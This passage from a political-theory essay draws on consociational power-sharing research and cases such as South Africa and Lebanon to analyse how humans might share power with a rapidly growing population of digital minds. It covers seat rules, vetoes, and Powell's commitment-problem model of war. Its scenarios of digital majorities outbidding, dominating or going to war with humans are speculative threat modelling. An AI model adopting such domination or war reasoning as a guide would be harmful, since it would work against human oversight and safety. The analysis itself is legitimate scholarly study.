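Ingham and Kolodny (2023), who use the same example in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, think this confuses having power with being among many people who vote the same way. Suppose a man prays for rain only when the forecast already predicts it. Rain usually follows, but he has no power over the weather. Similarly, if one white voter switched sides, the other two million would not follow, and that voter would lose just as a Black voter does.

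They also show that a voter who often loses can have more power than one who usually wins. Suppose there are five voters, one of whom usually loses by four to one. In a fraction p of votes, the same two others join that voter, who then wins by three to two and casts a deciding vote. On Abizadeh's own measure of power, this voter has more power than either of the two who never join them once p exceeds 3/23, or about 13 percent. So a minority that others sometimes need can have considerable power even if it usually loses.

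This is a strong objection to Abizadeh's account of individual power, but the minority still has a complaint. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that the complaint may instead be that the minority's wishes always go unmet, that the resulting laws oppress it, or that it has less power as a group. Each version would support a different remedy. Enforceable rights would address oppressive laws, for example, while a veto might address unequal group power.

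### The majoritarian reply

Many democrats would stop at enforceable rights. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) argue that majorities should not be able to override individual liberties or the democratic process, but should otherwise win elections and pass ordinary laws. They note that rules restraining the majority have often protected the powerful. Chile's military dictator Augusto Pinochet left behind a constitution with nine appointed senators, who kept his allies in control of the Senate after a centre-left coalition had won most of the elected seats. Levitsky and Ziblatt accept that such concessions can help persuade a ruling group to give up power, but object when the concessions become permanent. They cite South Africa's guaranteed cabinet seats as a concession designed to be temporary.

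A different majoritarian answer is to hold more votes. Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, argues that frequent referendums would break up persistent minorities, because people have many identities and nobody loses on every issue. A Catholic farmer who loses a vote on church taxes may win one on milk prices. This probably helps in Switzerland, but it assumes that a group's wins matter to it about as much as its losses. A human minority that often won votes on zoning and copyright would still want protection from a vote on whether to keep the air breathable.

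Even Christiano warns that when a majority might violate a minority's rights, giving power to a still smaller minority is not a reliable solution. South Africa is one of the clearest examples. But rights alone are not enough either, because someone has to enforce them. A group that can never influence the choice of judges, police or ministers depends on others to protect its rights.

### Four tests

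These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any rule that gives a group more power than its numbers would. The answers are very different for South Africa's two constitutions.

| Question | 1983 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Who drew the groups? | Officials, by racial classification | Voters, by choosing parties |
| Who was left out? | The Black majority | Parties below 5 percent of seats, from the cabinet only |
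| Was the veto mutual? | On amendments, but not on ordinary laws | Yes: any third of parliament could block a permanent constitution |
| What did the rules guard? | White control of government, land and taxes | A temporary share of office, basic rights and existing property |

The 1983 constitution largely failed all four tests, which makes it hard to defend as protection. A settlement can still be worth having if it fails only one. The interim constitution, for example, protected property that white people had acquired under laws that barred most of the population from buying land, and the ANC accepted this partly to avoid a civil war and an economic collapse.

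### If humans write the rules first

Humans may well write a constitution for both populations before digital minds have any say in it. Like the National Party, they would hold power and expect others to outnumber them. They would have a better excuse than the party did, because some of the digital minds would not exist yet and could not be consulted. Every constitution binds people born later, so their absence alone does not make the rules unjust, but it does make permanent rules harder to justify.

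Humans would need to draw the groups with particular care. They could split digital minds by manufacturer or model into dozens of small segments while counting all humans as one, much as South Africa divided the Black population. They could also set a standard for recognition that most digital minds could not meet. Shulman and Bostrom's non-discrimination principles would rule out excluding minds merely for running on silicon. Fast copying could justify limits on copying or on copies' votes, but not the exclusion of all digital minds.

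Digital minds would also need a veto if humans had one. If humans could block laws that threatened their food supply, digital minds should be able to block laws that let owners delete them or rewrite their values. Giving digital minds control over their own software standards, but letting a human president decide which standards counted as general affairs, would repeat one of the worst features of the 1983 constitution.

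Existing wealth is the hardest test to apply, because humans might need it more than white South Africans did. White workers could still earn a living after 1994, but if digital minds undercut human workers, those workers might have only property or public support to live on. Protecting some human wealth would then protect a vital interest. That argument supports a secure and decent income for every human, but not keeping all land and company shares in human hands, which would do nothing for the many humans who own neither. Mráz (2023) argues that permanent minorities should have equal status with as little departure from equal power as possible, which would favour guaranteeing that income directly over giving humans extra votes to defend their property.

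South Africa also offers a way to avoid writing rules too early. The negotiators of 1993, whom no general electorate had chosen, agreed on 34 principles and left an elected assembly to write the final constitution. A new Constitutional Court checked the assembly's text against the principles and sent it back once before approving it in December 1996. Humans could likewise write only an interim constitution, with a few fixed guarantees and a date by which an assembly of both populations had to replace it. But unlike the National Party in its talks with the ANC, humans would have shaped the preferences of the digital minds they were negotiating with.

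## What the cases and the statistical studies show together

South Africa went from a failed constitution to a workable one in ten years, but so much else changed in that decade that the new rules cannot be the whole explanation. The same problem arises in the other countries. Comparing all seven helps a little, because an explanation that fits one country must also fit the other six.

| Case | Relative size of groups | Speed of change | How the rules set shares | Who held the weapons | Outside guarantors | Result |
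|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium since 1970 | 60:40, plus under 1% | Slow; no language count since 1947 | Parity in cabinet; House seats follow residents | One national army | None | Peace, with long gaps between governments |
| Lebanon since 1943 | Christians 59% of registered citizens in 1932, 35% in 2006 | 3 points a decade | Fixed at 6:5, then 1:1 | Militias, later Hezbollah, beside a weak army | Rival foreign powers | War from 1975 to 1990, frequent deadlock since |
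| Northern Ireland since 1998 | Two groups, each between 43% and 54% | 5 points a decade | Election results, plus group vetoes | Britain; the IRA disarmed by 2005 | Britain and Ireland, mostly cooperating | Few killings; no working executive for over a third of the time |
| Cyprus, 1960–63 | 81:19 | Very little | Fixed at 70:30 | Rival irregular forces | Greece, Turkey and Britain, at odds | Collapse, later division |
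| Burundi since 2005 | 85:14:1 (estimate) | Unknown | Fixed at 60:40 or 50:50 | An army split equally, and a party militia | Mediators before the settlement | No ethnic war, but one-party rule |
| New Caledonia since 1998 | Kanak about 40% | 4 to 5 points a decade from 1956 to 1976, slower since | Elections on a closed roll | France | France, itself a party to the dispute | Mostly calm until the riots of 2024 |
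| South Africa, 1984–94 | White 15%, Black nearly 75% | Slow | Fixed at 4:2:1, with no Black chamber | The white government | None | Uprising, then majority rule |

Control of armed force is the factor that best matches the outcomes. In Lebanon and Cyprus, the groups had their own forces, and power-sharing gave way to war. In Burundi, Tutsi officers could undo the 1993 election because they commanded the army, and large-scale ethnic violence has not returned since Hutu and Tutsi each got half the places in it. In Belgium, neither language group could use the army against the other. In Northern Ireland and New Caledonia, a much stronger state (Britain and France, respectively) held most of the weapons, though many Irish nationalists and Kanak did not think that state was neutral.

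Research on ethnic groups in general supports the same conclusion. According to Economic Policy's *Mismatches in ethnic groups’ political and military power raise likelihood of civil conflict*, conflict becomes more likely when a group's military power, relative to the government's, is very different from its political power. Hezbollah in 2008 had far more military power than political power. But a close match can also be unjust, as in 1983, when white South Africans had nearly all of both.

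Several other lessons rest on one country each. Only Burundi has tested mixed party lists as a way to discourage ethnic campaigning, and only New Caledonia has closed its electoral roll to newcomers for decades. The Belgian balance, in which each large group is a minority somewhere that matters to it, has at least one parallel outside the seven cases. Schneckener found it in South Tyrol, where German-speakers are two thirds of the province's population but Italian-speakers are the majority in the larger region around it. Both places are rich and West European, so the balance may depend on more than the groups' relative sizes.

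### Lijphart's two main conditions

The absence of a majority segment is a poor predictor of success. Belgium has a 60 percent majority and the best record of the seven cases. No Lebanese sect has come close to half the population, yet the country had fifteen years of war. If the segments are Christians and Muslims, however, Lebanon has always had a majority, so the result partly depends on how the segments are defined. Burundi's majority is larger than Cyprus's was, and its quotas have lasted about six times as long, but mainly because they barely constrain the ruling party.

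Economic equality between groups predicts success somewhat better. Schneckener notes that Flanders was catching up with Wallonia in the 1960s, just before Belgium adopted power-sharing. In Northern Ireland, Britain set up a Fair Employment Agency in 1976 and passed a stronger law in 1989, which helped narrow the gap between Catholics and Protestants before the 1998 Agreement. In Cyprus the gap widened, and in Lebanon the Shia were the poorest large sect before the war. South Africa is the big exception, because its 1994 settlement survived enormous inequality, perhaps because the poorer group won the government while the richer one kept its property.

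South Tyrol met eight of Schneckener's eleven conditions, Northern Ireland met none in 1973 and five in 1998, and Bosnia met three in 1995. He concluded that the behaviour of leaders, such as their ability to persuade followers to accept a compromise, matters more than structural facts such as group size. But he had only six cases, and even seven are too few to separate the effects of Lijphart's nine conditions.

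### Refusing to count, freezing shares and adjusting them

Governments have dealt with changing populations in three main ways, and some have used more than one.

Lebanon refuses to hold a census at all, while Belgium refuses only to count the speakers of each language. Belgium's approach has worked much better, because it protects the language border without hiding where the population is growing. Governments can also count dishonestly. In *The State of the Field* (2005), the political scientist Monica Duffy Toft describes how they do this by changing a group's numbers, merging it into another group, or withholding the census. Stalin's officials used all three methods. They merged the Svans, the Laz and two other small nationalities into the Georgians, and classified census results from the 1930s that would have revealed the scale of a famine.

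Toft accepts the common view that a shift in the ethnic balance largely explains Lebanon's civil war, although the failed offer of equal seats in 1976 counts against this view. Toft adds that Lebanon produced an official population estimate in 1956 that most outside observers thought inflated the Christian figure. The estimate itself became a grievance, which suggests that a false count can be worse than none. Publishing a false count of digital minds, or no count, would be awkward because whoever owned the hardware would know roughly how many were running.

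Fixed shares are easier to defend when they are not presented as a measure of population. Lebanon's equal split has this advantage over its old six-to-five ratio. A power-sharing system also needs a lawful way to change the shares, which Cyprus lacked.

Northern Ireland adjusts most shares of office after every election. That alone would have reduced unionist power as the unionist vote fell, but the unionists' veto has not shrunk with their numbers. Combining adjustable offices with such a veto has the best record of the three methods, though that record comes almost entirely from Northern Ireland, where the balance between groups shifted slowly.

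### How selection can hide a benefit or exaggerate one

Governments do not adopt power-sharing at random, so simply counting wars with and without it can greatly overstate or understate its effect, even in a sample larger than seven countries.

Suppose there are 100 tense countries and 100 calm ones. Without power-sharing, 40 percent of the tense countries and 4 percent of the calm ones have a civil war within ten years. Power-sharing halves the risk in both groups. If leaders who fear war adopt it in 80 tense countries and only 20 calm ones, we would expect about 16 wars in the 100 countries with power-sharing and about 11 in the 100 without it, so power-sharing would look harmful. If mainly calm countries adopt it instead, the same comparison greatly exaggerates its benefit.

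| | Adopted in 80 tense and 20 calm countries | Adopted in 20 tense and 80 calm countries |
|---|---|---|
| Wars in the 100 countries with power-sharing | 16 | 6 |
| Wars in the 100 countries without it | 11 | 33 |

The true effect of power-sharing is to cut the risk by 50 percent in both columns, but it appears to raise the risk by almost half in the first and to cut it by more than 80 percent in the second.

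Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing countries with similar incomes, histories and levels of freedom, but they cannot measure everything that makes a country tense. They can also use an instrument, meaning something that influences whether a country goes to war only by affecting whether it shares power, but good instruments are very rare.

### Courts, quotas and federalism

In *Safeguarding Democracy*, Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) sorted 19 formal rules, recorded across 180 countries, into three types. Inclusive power-sharing guarantees groups a place in central government, through quotas, reserved posts or a mandatory grand coalition. Dispersive power-sharing gives authority to regions, as federalism does. Constraining power-sharing limits whoever governs, through independent courts, civilian control of the army and protected rights. They then asked which of the democracies that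 existed between 1975 and 2015 were still democracies five years later.

Across the whole sample, constraint helped democracies last, while inclusive and dispersive rules had no clear effect. The average democracy had a 95.1 percent chance of lasting five years. Increasing constraint by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between countries) raised that to 97.5 percent, about halving the risk of failure.

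All three types mattered in democracies that had fought a civil war in the previous ten years. For each type, the figures below compare a country at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th.

| Type of power-sharing | Change in five-year chance of democratic survival after a civil war |
|---|---|
| Constraining | +20.9% |
| Inclusive | +8.3% |
| Dispersive | −19.7% |

These results come from only 31 periods of post-war democracy. Only two of the post-war democracies with above-average inclusion broke down: Lebanon in 1976 and Pakistan in 1999. In one check, inclusive rules shortened the life of democracies with no recent war, which fits the view that quotas do more good than harm mainly when people are afraid of one another.

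Courts are not among Lijphart's four devices, so the most reliable type of power-sharing in this research is the one his theory covers least. Some of the effect may be selection, because leaders who obey judges would probably have respected elections anyway. Graham and colleagues measured the rules five years before the outcome, so that mid-crisis reforms would not distort the result, and controlled for civil liberties. They also used legal origins and colonial history as instruments for constraint. The result held, but colonial history could affect democracy in many ways other than through courts. Their data also record formal rules, which make Burundi look much more inclusive than it is.

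### Modelling the choice to share power

Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* seeks to explain selection with a model in which a government decides whether to share power with a rival group, and the group then decides whether to fight. The group fights if its chance of winning, *p*, minus the cost of fighting, *c*, is greater than the value of the government's offer. That value is the share of power offered, *x*, multiplied by the offer's credibility, Ω, which runs from 0 for a worthless promise to 1 for a certain one. An excluded group is offered nothing, so it fights if *p* is greater than *c*.

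Suppose that by fighting, the group would lose a tenth of the value of controlling the state, and the government would lose three tenths. The government can offer the group 40 percent of power, but the group sees only a 50 percent chance that the government will keep its promise, so the offer is worth 20 percent to the group.

- A group with less than a 10 percent chance of winning never fights, so the government excludes it.
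- A group with a chance between 10 and 30 percent fights if excluded and accepts the offer if not. The government shares power.
- A group with more than a 30 percent chance fights either way, so the government gains nothing by sharing.

If the promise were fully credible, the offer would keep the peace with any group whose chance of winning was between 10 and 50 percent. Credible institutions widen the range in which a bargain can work, but they do not remove the upper limit, because a group sure of winning would accept only a share close to everything.

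Wucherpfennig fitted a statistical version of this model to 853 politically relevant ethnic groups between 1946 and 2017. The data contain 29,734 yearly observations, 10,644 of them with power-sharing, and 221 outbreaks of conflict that killed at least 25 people in a year. Governments did mostly share power with groups strong enough to threaten them. Where institutions were weak, governments were most likely to share power with a group of about their own size and less likely to share it with a much larger one. After correcting for how governments chose which groups to share power with, Wucherpfennig found that power-sharing reduced conflict and that a standard method understated the benefit by almost 20 percent.

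That is useful evidence against the claim that power-sharing causes wars. But the correction relies on the model's assumed form rather than on anything like an experiment, so it is only as reliable as those assumptions. The model also allows only one rival at a time and uses population share to measure both a group's strength and the power it would receive.

Wucherpfennig's later book with Cederman and Hug, *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?* (2022), covers the same years and looks at who actually takes part in government, whatever the constitution requires. Hertie School's *Three questions with Julian Wucherpfennig on securing peace in multiethnic states* gives Switzerland, Ghana and Benin as examples of informal power-sharing. The book's inclusion of countries that never had a war is important because a sample of only post-war countries leaves out every case in which war was prevented.

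Fontana (2023) reviews the book in *Institutional designs to manage ethnic diversity in conflict-affected states* and reports that inclusion prevented first wars and made renewed ones less likely. The growing use of inclusion also helps explain why ethnic civil wars have declined over the past three decades. Regional autonomy worked too, especially for groups that also had seats in central government.

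This seems to conflict with the finding that dispersive rules damage post-war democracies. Part of the explanation is that the studies measure different outcomes, since a democracy can fail without a civil war. The book also follows groups that actually held regional power, whereas Graham and colleagues coded countries by their formal rules. Fontana thinks the book settles the argument over autonomy, which seems premature. Fontana is more convincing in criticizing the book for defining power-sharing so broadly that it is hard to distinguish from coalition government. Because of that definition, its results provide little evidence on whether adding a veto helps.

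Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) examined all independent states since 1945 and found that excluding large parts of the population on ethnic grounds made rebellion more likely, but that having many elites share power made violent infighting more likely. Lijphart's advice to keep the number of segments small therefore has some statistical support. That advice could be hard to follow if digital minds from each developer wanted their own seat.

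Fontana also discusses a 2020 book by Elisabeth King and Cyrus Samii on whether governments name ethnic groups in their laws. Leaders from the largest group are more willing to name them, and recognition promotes peace more under their rule. Leaders from a minority have more to fear from recognition because it can help the majority organise. If humans behave similarly, they will be more willing to recognise digital minds as a political group while humans are still the majority.

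### Peace settlements and outside guarantors

Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie's *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003) used survival analysis, which estimates how long something lasts before it fails, to study the 38 civil wars that ended in negotiation between 1945 and 1998. It distinguished political, territorial, military and economic power-sharing. Their later book, *Crafting Peace* (2007), found that settlements lasted best when they covered all four.

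Carrying out the terms matters as well as signing them. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell 2003) examines the 16 agreements between 1980 and 1996 that shared or divided military power, and finds that peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties fully implemented those terms. The contrast between Burundi's merged army and the Cypriot army that never formed fits this finding well.

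Selection could still account for much of it. Enemies who can agree on four kinds of power-sharing may already trust each other more than enemies who can agree on only one, and a sample of negotiated settlements cannot show what would have happened without negotiation. *The Illusion of “Peace through Power-sharing”* (Pospieszna and Schneider 2013) found that how a war ended helped determine whether a country adopted power-sharing rules, and that the rules did not prevent renewed conflict. Fontana notes that Hartzell and Hoddie's more recent work on democracy after civil wars finds benefits that they call small and sometimes slow to appear.

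Outside involvement also makes it hard to know how much of the peace to credit to power-sharing. *Mediation Resources Peace Agreements* (2024) explains that a side that gives up its weapons under a peace deal can no longer punish its opponent for breaking it. Foreign guarantors or peacekeepers can enforce the deal instead, or the parties can share power so that each can check the other. Many settlements use both. ERF (2020), a paper from a Middle Eastern economic research network, observes that power-sharing has spread sharply since the mid-1990s and that parties usually reach these settlements with outside help.

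In the seven cases, agreement between the guarantors mattered more than their number. Britain and Ireland mostly cooperated, while the foreign powers involved in Cyprus and Lebanon backed opposing sides. Belgium managed without a guarantor.

A guarantor is most valuable to a small group that is about to give up control. Wucherpfennig gives the example of Syria in 2011, where Alawites, 13 percent of the population, dominated a government facing a Sunni majority of 65 percent. Even a ruler who wanted to share power had reason to fear that Sunnis would soon remove the Alawites from power altogether, and nobody could credibly promise otherwise. Wucherpfennig suggests that peacekeepers could make such a promise credible before any fighting starts, but the United Nations had tried this only once, in Macedonia. Humans facing a digital majority might want similar protection. Other countries could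 provide it at first, but not if digital minds became the majority there too.

### Population shifts and civil war

Very few researchers have directly tested whether a change in group sizes leads to war. Toft wrote in 2005 that only a handful of articles in the major journals had addressed the question in fifteen years. Strand and Urdal's *Differential Growth, Political Instability and Violent Conflict* (2005) lists Lebanon, Bosnia, Northern Ireland and Palestine as places where researchers had blamed conflict on uneven growth between groups in case studies.

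Toft (2007), in *Ethnic Demographic Transitions and Civil War*, tests two theories against each other. Balance-of-power theory predicts that groups of similar strength will deter one another. Power-transition theory predicts that war is most likely when a weaker group is catching up with a stronger one. Toft classified 588 cases between 1945 and 1994 by whether the majority's and minority's shares of the population were growing, shrinking or static. In 471 of them, or 80 percent, neither share changed much.

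Where a shrinking majority lived beside a static minority, the estimated odds of civil war were more than five times as high as in the comparison cases. That estimate rests on 29 cases and is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from almost no increase to an increase of nearly thirtyfold. The most feared combination, a shrinking majority and a growing minority, had no clear effect on civil war in the 40 cases where it occurred.

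Faster population change made war more likely in most of the statistical models in Toft's *Population Shifts and Civil War* (2007), although the effect for minorities was unclear in two of the six. War was also more likely when the groups were closer in size, which favours power-transition theory. Toft concludes that this theory did better overall, but that how people perceive power matters more than the raw changes.

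This finding can be true even if Lijphart is right to list equal size as a favourable condition. Groups of equal strength each have some hope of winning a war, but each also has a good reason to offer the other a share of power. Wucherpfennig likewise finds that governments with weak institutions are readiest to share power with groups of about their own size. Nearly equal groups could therefore have both the best chance of negotiating a settlement and the greatest need for one.

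### The limit of the evidence

Human groups that are close in size stay close for a long time. In Northern Ireland between 2001 and 2021, Lebanon between 1932 and 2006, and New Caledonia between 1956 and 1976, the ratio of the growing group to the shrinking one rose by 1 to 2 percent a year, a rate at which it takes roughly forty to sixty years to double. A digital population that doubled every year would grow far faster than any group in the statistical studies of human groups. It would grow 32-fold within the five-year window that Graham and colleagues used, and about a thousandfold in the decade over which Toft measured change.

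The groups in the seven cases also needed one another's labour or restraint, so even the weaker side could usually make life worse for the stronger. White South Africans depended on Black workers, unionist strikers could shut down Northern Ireland's power supply, and a few hundred Kanak militants could make a small territory very expensive to govern. If digital minds came to run the factories, power stations and police without human help, a human strike or boycott might do them almost no harm.

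Finally, these studies mostly measure whether a country avoided war or remained a democracy, not whether it treated a minority well. Toft counted a conflict as a civil war only if the stronger side suffered at least 5 percent of the deaths, so a one-sided massacre would not qualify. Toft also found that a larger gap in size between groups was associated with a lower risk of war. If the same pattern held in a society with a hundred digital minds for every human, war would be unlikely, but perhaps only because the humans had no chance of winning.

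## The four devices when one population is far larger and still growing

Humans outnumbered a hundred to one might have no chance of winning a war, but they could still hold seats, vetoes and guaranteed incomes granted by an earlier settlement. The value of these guarantees depends on the population ratio k, and even more on how fast k changes.

### Seats

If seats follow population and there are k digital minds per human, humans hold 1/(1 + k) of the seats, or one in 101 when k is 100. Parity gives humans half the seats at any ratio. A rule that the British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 falls between the two. It makes a group's weight grow with the square root of its population, so the human share is 1/(1 + √k).

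| Digital minds per human (k) | Proportional seats | Penrose's rule | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

Penrose was thinking of councils in which one delegate votes for a whole country, as ministers do in the Council of the European Union. Maaser and Napel (2007), in *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems*, explain that the rule gives citizens of every country the same chance of indirectly deciding the outcome. A citizen's vote decides how the delegate votes only if the rest of the country splits evenly. If people vote independently, as if each tossed a coin, an even split is a tenth as likely in a country with a hundred times the population. Giving that country's delegate ten times the voting power offsets this.

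Kirsch (2007) reaches the same rule in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond* by finding the weights that keep a council's decisions closest to the popular vote. Each delegate should be weighted by the expected margin of the vote among the people they represent, because opposing votes cancel out. The average margin is about 80 votes among 10,000 independent voters and only about 800 among a million.

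A million copies with the same values and information would probably all vote the same way, so their votes would not cancel out and their margin would be a million. Kirsch shows that when voters share a strong common leaning, whatever the size of the group, the fair weight is again proportional to population. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2015) finds that polarisation between groups quickly has the same effect. The best mathematical argument for giving humans a weight of 9 percent instead of 1 percent therefore fails in the kind of society where humans would need the extra weight.

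One reply is that a million identical copies are one voter. Grimmett, in *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, points out that two common definitions of influence agree when voters are independent but can differ when they are not. A copy that alone changed its vote would not change the result, so in one sense it has no influence, but in another sense its influence is enormous, because anyone who knew its vote could predict all the others. Making copies share a vote would avoid this problem, provided that unrelated digital minds really did disagree with one another.

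Penrose's rule has a more basic weakness here: a larger share of the votes does not always bring more power. If humans and digital minds vote as two blocs, humans lose every disagreement with 9 percent of the votes, just as they would with 1 percent. The rule helps small groups only when there are several groups, and then the larger population gains by splitting up. If the digital minds in a society with k = 100 registered as 100 equal groups, each would be as large as humanity and get the same weight, so humans would be back to one vote in 101.

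Only parity protects humans when the two populations vote as blocs, but it makes votes very unequal. At k = 100, a human vote would weigh as much as a hundred digital votes. In Burundi, which has the greatest over-representation of the seven cases, the ratio is four to one.

### Growth within a single term

Suppose there is one digital mind for every hundred humans, or about 80 million, and that their number doubles every year. Digital minds would begin to outnumber humans during the seventh year and would pass a hundred for every human during the fourteenth.

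| Election | k | Human seats, proportional | Human seats, Penrose's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 99% | 91% |
| Year 5 | 0.32 | 76% | 64% |
| Year 10 | 10 | 9% | 24% |
| Year 15 | 328 | 0.3% | 5% |

Yearly doubling is a stress test rather than a forecast, but it is not far-fetched. In Shiller's median projection, the number of digital minds is about 5 million in 2030, and it grows slightly faster than this until 2035, when growth slows sharply.

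If the ratio of digital minds to humans doubles every year, it rises 32-fold in each five-year term. The parliament elected in year 5 would be 76 percent human, but humans would make up only 9 percent of the population by the time it dissolved. Digital minds would have good reason to call it illegitimate. At the next election, humans would lose two thirds of all seats at once, and the new majority could within weeks repeal the protections humans have under ordinary law. Northern Ireland's parties had a generation to adjust to a much smaller change.

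More frequent reallocation would smooth the drop without reducing it. The ratio would still rise by about 6 percent a month, and whoever owned the hardware could time the copying around the count.

### The limits of a veto

A group's veto, unlike its proportional share of seats, doesn't shrink as the other population grows. If any law on a protected subject needs a majority of human members, humans can block it as easily at k = 10,000 as at k = 1. This makes the veto the most valuable of Lijphart's devices to a group that expects to be a very small minority.

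A mutual veto lets either side block new laws, but it leaves existing laws in force. Suppose the law lets anyone who owns a chip run another digital mind on it. The digital population could then grow from 80 million to 800 billion without parliament passing a bill. Humans would need a new law to stop it, and digital members could block that law. Suppose instead that the law forbids any increase in the number of digital minds without the consent of both sides. Humans could then keep the population at its current size by withholding consent. The effect of the veto depends on which law is in force when the settlement begins, so negotiators should probably worry more about that law than about the veto.

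Markets can also hurt a minority without any legislation, so a human chamber would have no bill to veto if, for example, the price of electricity tripled. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that AI systems able to outbid humans for land, energy and materials would leave humans with less without going to war.

Speed causes other problems. Belgium's alarm bell gives the cabinet 30 days to consider a disputed bill. For a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, that is about 82 years of subjective time. Shulman and Bostrom think speeds of at least this order are likely, given enough hardware. Some digital politicians might find the wait intolerable, while others would use it to plan for possible human replies. Lijphart expected leaders to use their vetoes sparingly, but he was writing about leaders who all experienced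 time at the same rate.

Fast legislators could also submit ten thousand bills in an afternoon, far more than human members could read. For a human veto to work, bills on protected subjects would have to fail unless human members voted for them. Human members would need a limit on how many bills they had to consider, or they would end up relying on AI systems to tell them which ones mattered.

### Who would speak for digital minds

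In a grand coalition with five human and five digital ministers, humans would choose theirs through parties, as they do now. It is much less clear who would choose the digital ministers.

Caviola and Saad's respondents expected companies to lead the production of digital minds in the first decade, mostly in a few powerful countries such as the United States and China. Companies would therefore shape most of the early digital electorate, and some would prefer that it had no political views. Bradley and Saad imagine that the company running their emulation, Emma, forbids her to develop or express political views because it wants a product that won't annoy customers. They count this among the ways the company may wrong her. Under such a ban, a digital minister could consult only the company, because the minister's constituents could not form or share political views of their own.

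Asking the systems themselves whether they are conscious would be of limited help. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected many digital minds to demand legal protection or further rights. They expected only a minority of systems without experience to claim to have it, and only a minority of conscious systems to deny being conscious. But in a very large population, even a small minority could decide who held the digital seats.

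Digital leaders might be better than human ones at delivering what they promise. Brian Faulkner lost power in Northern Ireland because most unionists rejected the compromise he had made for them. Bostrom and Shulman note that if an AI's goals do not refer to itself, copying it produces a population with the same aims. The leader of such a group would not need to persuade its members. But Bostrom and Shulman also warn that exact copies would let an attacker test ways of manipulating one copy and then use whatever worked on the rest, so a single successful attack could replace a coalition partner's entire electorate.

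### Many digital segments instead of one

Digital minds from different developers, or with different purposes, might form rival segments. This could satisfy Lijphart's condition that no segment has a majority, but it might not protect humans.

If k = 100 again and digital minds form 20 equal segments, each segment has just under 5 percent of the votes and humans have 1 percent. Humans decide the result whenever the digital segments split ten against ten, which happens 18 percent of the time if every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely. By this measure, humans have exactly as much power as each digital segment, with only a fifth as many votes. But if the same digital population forms 21 equal segments, it can't split evenly, and the human vote never changes the result.

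Real coalitions are messier than this, and a skilful human party might often find a digital partner. But a minority whose power depends on the balance among other groups can lose that power when the balance shifts, even if no one attacks it. Rival digital segments could also unite on the subjects that matter most to humans, since nearly all of them would benefit from cheaper energy and fewer limits on copying. The digital population would also have to form these segments itself, because if humans imposed them, they would be repeating South Africa's division of its Black majority.

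Humans have good reason not to split into rival groups. Mohseni shows in a bargaining model that if AI systems can buy what they need from any of several human groups, those groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Competition between AI systems for human partners raises the human share, but only up to the value of what humans contribute, and that value falls towards zero as AI systems learn to do without humans.

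### Matters that the two sides cannot divide

Autonomy would work well for much of public life. Digital minds could run their own courts for disputes between copies, set standards for training new minds and keep whatever culture they developed. Humans could keep their schools, hospitals and family law. Neither group would need the other's consent on these matters.

Energy is much harder to separate. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If digital minds needed no more than that, the 820 billion of them in a society with k = 100 would use about 16 terawatts, compared with the roughly 20 that all of humanity uses now. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, thinks humans may keep well-paid work even when AI is better at every task, because the amount of AI is limited. But he makes an exception for the case where energy can be turned into more computing, because it could then be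 profitable to starve humans to run more AI.

Land raises the same problem, since a field can hold either wheat or solar panels. A border would determine who governs the field, but not who can afford to buy it.

Security problems can also spread from one population to the other. Bostrom and Shulman observe that killing a country's human population destroys its production, whereas an attacker who hacks and replaces a digital population, leaving the hardware intact, takes over that production. If each side policed only its own computers, a weak defence on one side could give a criminal or a foreign power the means to attack the other.

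Human power-sharing has never had to regulate births. Lebanon's sects each have their own marriage law, and families do not need parliament's approval to have another child. A digital population's right to copy itself is harder to treat as a private matter, because at these speeds copying changes every other group's share of seats, income and electricity. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, finds a similar difficulty with a right to self-improvement. Any compromise that allows a little self-improvement also shifts power a little, so the two sides cannot bargain over it as they would over a budget.

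### Why a rising population cannot promise restraint

The commitment problem remains even if both sides agree on a fair division of seats and income and digital minds sincerely want to keep the bargain. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know a guarantee will be worthless once the rising side dominates.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works out when a coming shift in power is enough to cause a war, even if both sides are rational and fully informed. In the model, the two sides share a yearly income, and all present and future income is worth 1 in total. War would destroy a fraction d of that total. The discount factor δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's. The digital side's chance of winning a war is p this year and q from next year on.

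1. If humans fight now, they win with probability 1 − p and keep what the war has not destroyed. Fighting is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to them.
2. If they hold back, digital minds can give them all of this year's income, which is worth 1 − δ.
3. From next year, digital minds could get q(1 − d) by fighting, so humans cannot believe a promise to accept less. The most that humans can expect from then on is 1 − q(1 − d), discounted by δ.
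4. Adding the two amounts gives a best credible offer of 1 − δq(1 − d). Humans prefer to fight if (1 − p)(1 − d) is larger, which simplifies to δq − p > d/(1 − d).

The left side measures how much power is about to shift, and the right side measures how much both parties would lose by fighting. With d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, the threshold on the right is 0.25.

| | Slow shift | Fast shift |
|---|---|---|
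| Digital side's chance of winning | 0.50, then 0.52 | 0.30, then 0.90 |
| δq − p | −0.006 | 0.555 |
| Value to humans of fighting now | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Best offer humans can believe | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Result | A bargain can hold | Bargaining fails |

The war in the fast case leaves both sides worse off than a 60 to 40 split in favour of humans would. Digital minds would get only 0.24 from a war this year, less than the 0.40 the split would give them. But by next year they could win 0.72 by force, so nobody believes they would keep to the split.

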